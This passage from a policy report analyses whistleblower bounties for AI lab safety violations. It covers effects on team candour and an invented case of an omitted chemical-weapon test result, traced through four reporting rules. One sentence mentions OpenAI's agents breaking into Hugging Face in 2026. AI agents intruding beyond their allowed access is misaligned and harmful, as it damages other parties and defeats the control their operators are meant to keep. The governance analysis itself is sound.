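Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered these problems in a 2023 report on bounties for people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The report supported trials, but warned that leaks of weights or training details, and the harmful outputs testers produce, would become more serious as models grew more capable. It recommended that organisers announce their disclosure policy in advance and, for public contests, publish every submission they consider safe. Otherwise, a bounty might pay people to keep quiet about dangers they would have made public. A whistleblower office could also keep dangers from the public if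 employees went to it instead of the press and it then did nothing. It could avoid this by publishing the type of violation and the outcome of each case, without the technical details.

Some employees need advice before they decide whether to report. Third Opinion, the anonymous consultation service, chooses experts together with the insider. The evaluator could ask these experts, without naming the lab or sharing the transcript, whether a score above a certain level on a certain kind of test would normally delay a release. If they told her that such scores were routine, she might decide not to report, and no hazardous detail would have left the lab.

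If the evaluator asks only general questions, the experts may be unable to judge an unusual result without seeing it. But the more she tells them, the easier she and her lab are to identify. Section 1833(b) would not protect her if she shared trade secrets with experts who were neither officials nor lawyers. If the programme pays a bounty, an expert who recognised the lab could also report it first and claim the award, so the programme should bar advisers from claiming awards for anything they learn in a consultation.

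Another difficulty is that each employee may know only part of the story. Psst.org, a non-profit, lets people deposit what they know and helps them decide what to do if their accounts fit together. Wilson and colleagues think such coordination would have helped the Boeing employees who each saw safety hazards without knowing about one another. Several partial accounts might persuade a regulator to investigate without anyone copying a transcript. But a collection of deposits from many labs would be an attractive target for thieves, so employees should deposit descriptions of hazardous files and leave the files where they are.

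## Trust and candour inside research teams

A lab finds many of its models' faults because researchers mention odd results to each other before anyone knows what they mean. Critics fear that a bounty would discourage this, because an engineer who questions a safety test in a meeting may give a colleague material for a paid report. She may then keep later doubts to herself, leave them out of her notes, or ask her manager to let fewer people see the results. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the lab will miss faults it would have caught before.

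Neither the United States nor the European Union yet pays specifically for AI safety reports, so nobody can have measured how such a bounty affects research teams. Testing the fear that a bounty would make researchers less candid would require evidence for each step leading to that outcome. For example, researchers might dislike a bounty but still talk to each other as before.

| Step | What an investigator would have to observe | What else could explain it |
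|---|---|---|
| Staff think a colleague might profit from what they say | More staff give this as a worry after the bounty begins | Fear of managers |
| They share fewer doubts | Fewer objections per project in meetings and reviews | Tighter deadlines, or fewer faults |
| They write less down | Vaguer test reports for the same number of tests | Lawyers' advice about lawsuits |
| The lab restricts access | Fewer people can open test results | Protection against theft |
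| The lab finds fewer faults | Outside testers find more faults that the team missed | Models have become harder to test |

Even a small loss of candour could matter, because several people usually have a chance to catch the same mistake. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes an example from Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn. A doctor who prescribes four times the right dose harms the patient only if the pharmacist and the nurses let it pass. Suppose three researchers each have an independent 80% chance of speaking up about a fault. All three will stay silent about eight faults in every 1,000. If each researcher's chance falls to 60%, that number rises to 64.

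### Experiments with cartels

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) directly tested whether people talk less when a partner can report them. In the experiment, 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome played companies setting prices. Two players earned 100 points each per round if they competed and 180 each if they both kept to the best joint price. A player who secretly undercut that price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

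Before setting prices, the players could agree to discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. In most versions of the game this was illegal. The authority had a 10% chance of discovering a cartel in each round, and the fine was 200 points, worth about one euro. Players could also report their own cartel. Under the first set of rules, both members then paid the fine. Under the second, a player who reported alone escaped it. Under the third, that player also collected the partner's fine as a reward.

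| | No law | Fines only | Immunity | Immunity and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players outside a cartel who offered to talk | 83.5% | 56.6% | 37.7% | 48.4% |
| Pairs outside a cartel who formed one | 71.6% | 31.5% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Rounds with a cartel in which a member reported it | n/a | 9.2% | 50.7% | 93.7% |

Immunity made players much less willing to talk, but adding a reward did not reduce talk any further. Players offered to talk more often when there was a reward, mainly because some of them wanted to lure a partner into a cartel and collect the reward for reporting it. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them.

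Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) ran a second experiment, reported in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, to find out whom the players feared. The 256 participants were students in Rome, and none could earn a reward. In one version the authority could not discover a cartel by itself, so a player could be fined only if somebody reported. With immunity and a fine of 1,000 points, the share of players who chose to talk was still almost 50 percentage points lower than with no law, and 25.8 points lower than with the same fine and no immunity. Giving the authority a 2% chance of discovery made little further difference, which suggests that the players feared each other more than the authority.

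These results are only partly relevant to a lab. Talking was the offence in the game, so there was no useful conversation for reporting to discourage. A player whose partner reported also paid the fine personally, whereas an AI lab would pay any fine that followed from a researcher's frank remark. This difference probably matters, because Bigoni and colleagues found that players with immunity talked less when the fine was larger, even though the chance of discovery was proportionately lower. A researcher has less to fear than the players did, unless her managers punish her for the remark.

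The experiments suggest that payment may add less to people's caution than critics expect. Staff who know that a colleague can safely report them may already be careful before anyone offers an award. But the reward in the game was about one euro, and a multimillion-dollar award might have a different effect.

### Informers in East Germany

In the 1980s, about 1% of East Germans secretly informed for the Stasi, the state security service. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Some Stasi district offices relied on informers more heavily than others. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) used this variation to compare how people behaved after reunification in counties on either side of district borders.

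Where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher (a difference of more than a third of the average density), people's trust in strangers was 0.1 of a standard deviation lower. Their monthly income was €84 lower, and they spent more time unemployed. The first version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), also reported fewer patents per person, which would be the most relevant result for a research lab, but the abstract of the 2019 version doesn't mention patents.

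East Germany is a distant comparison. The Stasi collected information about people's private lives for a state that suppressed opposition, while a bounty programme would collect evidence that a company had broken a published rule. Lichter and colleagues also compared places with more and fewer informers, which doesn't show what payment does. But their study suggests that distrust can last long after the informing stops, which is a reason to be cautious about experimenting with bounties. If an AI bounty damaged openness, abolishing the bounty might not immediately restore it.

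### Errors on hospital wards

Hospital teams are more like research teams, because skilled staff notice faults in shared work and have to decide whether to mention them. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises Edmondson's 1996 study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit.

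Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but more came to light in them. A unit's error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with its staff's rating of the nurse manager's coaching. The correlation was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and a statistically insignificant 0.31 for those that also appeared in the chart reviews. Staff in the well-led units may therefore have been more willing to admit errors, rather than having made more of them. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

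With only eight units, the study can't show that good management caused the openness. It also examined fear of a manager, not of a colleague who might be paid for reporting them. It is most useful as a warning about how to measure a bounty's effects. If researchers started hiding problems, the lab would record fewer faults and might appear safer. An investigator would need a count that didn't depend on what staff chose to report. Outside testers could examine a sample of models and compare the faults they found with those the team had recorded.

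### Secrecy that labs already have

Even if no regulator pays for tips, AI labs have good reason to restrict access to protect their models and methods from thieves and rivals. Employees also have other reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's old exit contracts, for example, threatened people's equity. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book criticising the company. It also cites reports that Meta's October 2025 layoffs fell particularly heavily on safety and privacy staff who reviewed projects for risks. A bounty for safety reports doesn't exist yet, so it can't be the cause if engineers at Meta now raise fewer doubts.

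Comparing similar labs with and without a bounty, as suggested earlier for hotline records, could also separate these effects. Suppose 200 people can read safety-test results at each of two similar labs before a bounty covers one of them. A year later, 80 people can read them at the covered lab and 100 at the other. The covered lab has removed access for 120 people, but 100 of those cuts would probably have happened without the bounty, so at most about 20 are due to it.

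The timing of a change could still mislead an investigator. If a bounty had begun in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in would also have given every lab a new reason to tighten its controls. The investigator would have to ask managers why they had made each change.

Labs could protect hazardous details without hiding the conclusions. Only a few people need to read a transcript that explains how to make a chemical weapon. Everyone working on the model could still see the score, the limit in the safety framework and the resulting decision. Restricting access to the scores as well would be harder to defend on security grounds, and would make it easier to identify anyone who reported one.

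### Evaluators and written findings

Unlike most employees, evaluators produce material for accusations in their ordinary work. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model has scored above the limit at which the lab's framework requires extra safeguards before release. She isn't alleging any wrongdoing, but if managers then release the model without those safeguards, her report becomes the best evidence of a breach. An engineer who has read it could send the findings to a regulator and claim the award. If the programme excluded evaluators as compliance staff, she would get nothing, though the same rule might also bar the engineer from profiting from her work.

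It is hard to predict how this would affect her next report. If she worries that managers will blame her for the fine, she may write vaguely or deliver bad news by phone. But if she hopes for a share of an award, or wants to be able to prove later that she warned the lab, she has a reason to record exact scores and dates. An average across researchers could hide a serious problem if those who write less are the ones testing the most dangerous models.

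Fines give managers a reason to discourage written findings, since a document that proves a breach can cost the lab millions. Bounties strengthen that reason by making it more likely that someone will tell the regulator about the document. Legislators could respond by requiring labs to keep a record of every safety test and fining them for missing records. A manager who told staff to write nothing down would then give them another violation to report.

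Some whistleblower protections could also affect what evaluators write. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs. They also recommend presuming that any dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a protected disclosure is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. This presumption would always cover an evaluator who reported a danger every few weeks. Her managers might find it hard to discipline her even for poor work, so they might ask for fewer written findings. The law could avoid this by starting the 90 days only when she says that the lab has failed to deal with a danger or breach. Routine test reports would still be protected, but without the presumption.

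### When distrust is useful

Supporters of bounties can reply that some people ought to distrust each other. Bigoni and colleagues point out that partners in an illegal scheme need to trust each other because they can't go to court to enforce their agreement. If two executives want to delete a failed test, each should worry that the other will report it. The bounty has worked if that worry stops them from agreeing to delete the test, even if it also harms their relationship.

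This reply is convincing only if honest staff can tell that they are not part of such a scheme. A researcher who knows that deleting results is illegal can avoid it and speak freely about everything else. But if her lab's framework is ambiguous, she can't know whether a doubt she raises today will look like proof of a breach in six months. She may also be easier to silence than the executives, because honest researchers still discuss their doubts by email, which people who are knowingly hiding something have probably already learned to avoid.

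Legislators could reduce the problem by paying only for reports of clear and deliberate violations, such as destroying records or lying to a regulator. Few remarks in a research meeting would then qualify for payment. But the rule would also exclude violations caused by carelessness, including some serious ones.

A bounty could also tempt people to set traps, as some players in the cartel game did. An engineer might encourage a colleague to skip a test and then report the colleague for it. The SEC's rule against paying whistleblowers for violations they planned would help, but the colleague would have to prove who had suggested skipping the test.

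Scrapping the award would not remove every reason to distrust colleagues. In a cartel experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, when players had neither immunity nor a reward, 28.6% of those whose partners had undercut them reported the cartel, even though they had to pay the fine too. The researchers concluded that the players wanted to punish those partners.

### Aviation's penalty waivers

American aviation encourages people to report mistakes by offering relief from penalties instead of money. The system began after an investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing information, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which acts as a third party, rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting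 Program* (2021).

A pilot who files a report within ten days can have the penalty for a violation waived. The main conditions, according to NASA, are that the violation was inadvertent and that the pilot hadn't committed another in the previous five years. Shackelford, a law firm, adds that the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents and that the FAA can still record the violation. AOPA says that pilots often file reports to get the waiver, so self-interest can produce candour without payment.

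The system mainly helps people who report their own mistakes, whereas a bounty usually pays people for reporting someone else's. Its success with pilots therefore can't show whether colleagues would keep talking openly under a bounty. But an AI regulator could combine the two. Suppose a team accidentally skips a required test and reports the mistake soon after noticing it. If the regulator waives the lab's fine, there is no money to pay an award, so a colleague gains nothing by reporting the same mistake later. If the team knowingly hides the missing test, the fine still applies and a colleague who reports it can still earn an award.

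The waiver would have to cover the lab, because the lab would pay the fine. A lab might then file reports about everything it did in the hope of avoiding fines. Aviation's limits on waivers would help, particularly the rule against repeated violations, but that rule requires five years without a single mistake, which may be too much to ask of a company with thousands of employees. The regulator could instead refuse a waiver if the lab had made the same mistake before and not fixed the cause.

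### Awards for teams

Sharing an award with the people whose work made the report possible could also protect trust. If an engineer reported a breach using an evaluator's findings, the evaluator would get part of the money and have less reason to resent the engineer or hide her next result.

Sharing an award leaves less for the person who takes the risk. If a team of five split a $2 million award equally, each person would get $400,000. Even if the team were certain to win, that is less than the $557,000 that the median Anthropic engineer stood to lose on average in the earlier example. Each of the five would prefer somebody else to report. If the reporter received half instead, she would get $1 million and the others $250,000 each, which would make reporting worthwhile for her if she was reasonably sure of success.

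An office would also have to decide who belonged to the team. Asking the lab could reveal the reporter's identity, and if the office paid her colleagues, they would learn that one of them had gone to the regulator. The office could wait until the case was over and let people apply separately, as the SEC does. Some colleagues might refuse money for a report they thought was wrong.

A whole team might also arrange a violation to share the award. In the cartel game, two players could have taken turns reporting each other at no cost on average, but none did. This is only mildly reassuring, because the players were anonymous and could discuss only prices, while colleagues at a lab can plan together for months. Keeping the total award well below the fine would not stop them, because the lab would pay the fine. Here too, the programme would have to deny awards to anyone who planned the violation.

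### Paying for internal reports

Labs could also pay employees for reporting problems internally, without waiting for a law. They could pay for a well-supported warning about a danger even when no rule has been broken, which a bounty funded by fines can't do. A lab can confirm a test result in days, and an employee who reports internally usually takes less risk than one who goes to a regulator.

These payments could compete with some external awards. In the earlier example, reporting one SB 53 violation was worth $20,000 to $60,000 on average, ignoring the threshold for payment. If a lab offered $50,000 for an internal report of the same problem, its employees would have little financial reason to report it externally instead. The lab could not match an award of millions that might follow a European fine, but most problems would never lead to one.

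Paying individuals could also harm candour, because a researcher who notices something odd might keep it to herself until she has enough evidence to claim the payment, even if a colleague could have explained it in a minute. Paying the whole team for each serious fault it found and fixed before release would give her a reason to ask her colleagues. The lab would have to judge how severe each fault was, since paying for every fault would encourage trivial reports and a bonus for having few faults would encourage people to hide them.

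Managers should not decide whether to pay for a report that might delay their own release. Ganz and Koch recommend that internal channels be independent of executives and the legal team, ideally under the board's control, and the board could decide on payments too. Employees must also remain free to go to a regulator after taking the money. Otherwise a lab could pay an evaluator $50,000 for reporting a dangerous result and leave the fault unfixed, knowing she had agreed to say nothing more.

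## One safety report followed through four sets of rules

In this invented case, an AI lab tests whether its new model can help a novice make a chemical weapon, and the model scores above the limit in the lab's safety framework. The framework commits the lab to publishing the result of every such test, but the published safety report omits this one. On day 0, an engineer preparing the model for release sees the score in an internal review and notices the omission. The release is on day 14. She does not work on risk and doesn't know why the result is missing.

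### Whether the timing is realistic

Fourteen days is longer than many outside testers get. The blogger miclchen compiled public figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with it, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a week. The testing group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. A lab's own staff may have longer than outsiders, but two weeks between an important result and a release is plausible.

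Publishing the safety report two weeks before general release is less usual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company publishes each report alongside the model's release, so an engineer there would normally find the omission in a draft. A bounty might then pay her nothing, because the lab would not yet have published anything false. In June 2026, however, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) when a small group of partners received the model, with general release planned for "the coming weeks". The invented lab does the same, so some partners already have the model before its general release on day 14.

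The omission may also be innocent. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and bases its final decision on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it, so the failed test may have been run on an earlier version. The lab may also plan to add the result later. OpenAI planned to update its GPT-5.6 report at general release. It also amended its GPT-6 Astra report on 22 and 29 September, after releasing the model (OpenAI, 2026).

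Even expert outsiders can struggle to check such explanations. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but the AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Suppose 20 engineers at different labs each find an omission like this. Ten of the omissions have an innocent explanation, five are careless mistakes that the labs would correct if someone pointed them out, and five are deliberate.

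### What happens under each rule

Suppose the authority fines only deliberate omissions, and the fine is $10 million. It can prove four of the five if the lab has no warning, but only three if the lab is warned. The authority takes four days to screen a report before it demands documents from the lab, and three more days to reach a view. These times are optimistic, given how long California has waited for OpenAI's answers.

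| Rule | Lab learns | Authority learns | Authority reaches a view | Engineer's average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection without payment | Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 | None |
| Dodd-Frank-style bounty | Day 6 | Day 2 | Day 9 | $400,000 |
| Bounty that requires an internal report first | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 18 | $300,000 |
| Bounty that pays more for an internal report, with a three-day wait | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 11 | $450,000 |

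**Protection without payment.** The law protects the engineer whether she tells the lab or the authority, and she has no award to lose by talking to colleagues. She would probably start by asking the evaluator who ran the test. In the ten innocent cases, he might be able to tell her in a minute which version failed. If he can't, she goes to the compliance office on day 1.

If the office only has to update her monthly, as SB 53 requires for its internal channels, she may hear nothing until day 31, when the model has been public for 17 days. She could go outside sooner, but nothing in the rule encourages her to. If she does, she can describe the score and where to find it without sending anything hazardous. New York's Attorney General already has a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The engineer is paid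 nothing for reporting and risks her career, though a retaliation claim might recover some of her losses.

Under a **Dodd-Frank-style bounty** law that protects only people who have reported to the authority, her lawyer will tell her to file there first, and she does so on day 2. She doesn't ask the evaluator about the missing result, because he might file before her or mention her question to a manager. All 20 cases therefore reach the authority, including the ten that a colleague might have explained. The lab learns of the problem on day 6, when the authority demands its documents, and has eight days left to correct a careless mistake.

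She has a one in five chance of a 20% award, or $2 million, so her expected award is $400,000. To make her tip stand out, she may attach the internal review, the emails about it and perhaps the test transcript, which contains instructions for making the weapon.

**A bounty that requires an internal report first.** Suppose the law requires her to give the lab a reasonable time to respond, and her lawyer suggests ten days. She tells the lab on day 1 and the authority on day 11, too late for the authority to reach a view before the release. Nothing hazardous needs to leave the lab in those ten days, but she might copy the evidence to her own computer if she fears that executives will delete it.

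The exceptions for danger and likely retaliation might let her file on day 2, but the authority won't decide whether one applied until she claims her award. If there is a one in three chance that it will decide none applied, filing immediately is worth about $267,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for waiting. She therefore has a financial reason to wait even if she thinks the lab is dishonest. A clearer exception would cover any report about a model that the lab plans to release within 30 days. Nobody would then have to judge how dangerous the model was, but at many labs the exception might apply most of the time.

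**A bounty that pays more for reporting internally first.** The engineer can receive 30% of the fine if she tells the lab first and gives it three days to answer, but only 15% if she goes straight to the authority. An adequate answer must come from someone who did not approve the safety report, and must either identify the version that failed and show that the release version passed, or correct the report. If the lab answers in time, the innocent and careless cases end there. In the deliberate cases, the engineer goes to the authority on day 4 and describes the documents instead of attaching them.

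Warning the lab reduces her chance of an award from four in 20 to three in 20, so the award for reporting internally must be more than a third larger to make up for this. Here it is twice as large, so reporting internally is worth $450,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for going straight to the authority.

Under this rule, she gets nothing if the lab corrects a careless omission, even though the public should want that outcome. She might even hope for a bad answer, or treat a good one as inadequate. The programme could pay her a fixed sum for a correction, and the authority could decide from the lab's written reply whether the answer was adequate.

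All three average awards are less than the $557,000 that the median Anthropic engineer stood to lose on average in the earlier example. An engineer who reports under any of these rules therefore needs another motive or a good chance of keeping her name secret.

### A 120-day look-back period for a 14-day decision

If the authority needs seven days to reach a view before the release, the engineer has to file by day 7, at most six days after her internal report on day 1. The SEC's 120-day look-back period would run until day 121, when the model would have been public for 107 days.

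She could file much sooner than the 120-day limit, but the look-back period keeps her place ahead of later reporters until then, so she has little reason to hurry. Delay matters less for the SEC, which can still punish a past fraud and recover money months later. The authority in the invented case can still fine the lab on day 121, but it can't take back what people have already learned from the model.

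The programme could give her a reason to file early by paying more for a report that arrived before the release. The SEC can similarly pay more for information about a continuing violation that is harming investors.

A fixed three-day wait would also be too long in some cases. If the engineer found the omission three days before release, the wait would use up all the remaining time. Legislators could instead limit the wait to a fifth of the time left, which would be just under three days in the invented case and one day if the release were five days away. If the authority needed two weeks, any wait would be too long, so she would have to tell both the lab and the authority immediately.

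### Who can still delay the release

The lab can postpone its release at any time before day 14, but in December 2026 nobody else has a clear general power to delay it.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks labs to share their most capable models with the government before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days of access before the lab gives the model to trusted partners. But participation is voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that labs do not need a licence or advance clearance. CAISI has agreements to test models from five major labs but lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

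The government can sometimes get a delay anyway. OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Representative Ted Lieu has said the Commerce Department used an export law to temporarily hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner (*Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*, 2026). A federal official who heard from the engineer on day 4 might therefore persuade the lab to wait. California could fine the lab under SB 53, but the fine would not stop the release.

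Proposed laws would give the government a firmer power to delay releases, but only in emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would require an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let only the Commerce Department seek to block a model, and only through a federal court in Washington, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Under either proposal, the engineer would need evidence that the model was dangerous, probably including the test transcript, because a missing test result would not be enough on its own.

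Inside the lab, she needs to reach somebody who can overrule the release team. Six large AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. They have since agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that they also promised to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. If the companies keep these promises, an engineer will have more people to tell on day 1.

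Outside testers cannot dependably replace an insider. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 under a nondisclosure agreement and says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

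### Where the safeguards conflict

Telling the lab first filters out mistakes but may warn the people responsible for a deliberate omission. If all 20 engineers go straight to the authority, it reviews 20 reports and proves four violations. If they tell the lab first and the lab answers the innocent and careless cases in time, the authority reviews five reports and proves three violations. At five days per review, the authority saves 75 days of work but fails to prove one of the four violations.

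Saving 75 days helps a busy authority more. The overloaded office described earlier, with its good half-day screen, could find about seven more sound reports in that time. An authority with staff to spare would lose a case and get little use from the extra time.

The engineer could reduce the risk by filing a sealed report with the authority on day 1, containing digital fingerprints of the documents. The authority would open it only if she asked on day 4, and would then order the lab to preserve its records the same day. The fingerprints would prove what the documents said before the lab knew of her complaint, and the authority would spend no time on the report if the lab gave her a good answer. But executives would still have three days to delete files or agree on a story.

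A short deadline weakens the filter. If labs could explain only seven of the ten innocent omissions within three days, the other three would reach the authority. With ten days, labs might explain all ten, but the authority would then have too little time before the release.

The law must also define what starts the three days. If a casual question to the evaluator counted, colleagues might treat every question as the first step towards a report to a regulator. If only a formal complaint counted, the engineer could ask questions freely, but several days might pass before the period began.

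Demanding more proof creates another conflict. If the authority accepted only reports with the full test transcript attached, engineers who can't open the transcript couldn't report to it, which would remove some weak reports and some sound ones. The other engineers would be sending out transcripts that contain instructions for making a chemical weapon, and half of those copies would come from labs that have done nothing wrong.

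A reader could not tell from the transcript whether the omission was innocent, because that depends on which version the lab tested and what happened to the result afterwards. A staged report that gave the version number and date would be safer and more useful here.

Penalties for false reports can also deter the honest engineer. Suppose a liar who knows that a lab is innocent has a 5% chance of winning a $2 million award. A penalty of about $105,000 would cancel out the liar's expected gain. If the authority imposed it after every report that did not lead to a fine, the honest engineer under the Dodd-Frank-style bounty would have a four in five chance of paying it. This would cost her $84,000 on average, about a fifth of her expected award. Under protection without payment, she would face the same penalty with no award to offset it.

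The authority should therefore punish only people who knew their reports were false. Protection laws already allow for honest uncertainty. Illinois, for example, protects any employee who believes in good faith that she is reporting a substantial and specific danger, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But the engineer might still worry officials would mistake an error for a lie, especially if the lab accused her of lying. Such a narrow penalty would also miss people who exaggerate without quite lying.

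The table compares the four rules in the invented case.

| Rule | Bypass | Weak reports | Hazardous detail | Trust in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection without payment | Unlikely, but the authority may hear after the release | Colleagues can explain many of them first | Little needs to leave the lab | She can question colleagues without risking an award, but may still fear managers |
| Dodd-Frank-style bounty | Likely, and the lab loses five of its 14 days | All 15 innocent and careless cases reach the authority | Highest risk, because she wants her tip to stand out | She has a reason not to ask the evaluator |
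| Internal report required first | Rare unless she relies on an exception | The lab can resolve most of them | Less is sent, but she may copy files while she waits | The lab hears first, but colleagues know she may later claim an award |
| More for an internal report, three-day wait | Possible, but it halves her percentage | The lab resolves those it can answer in three days | Low if the authority accepts descriptions and fingerprints | Depends on whether an ordinary question starts the three days |
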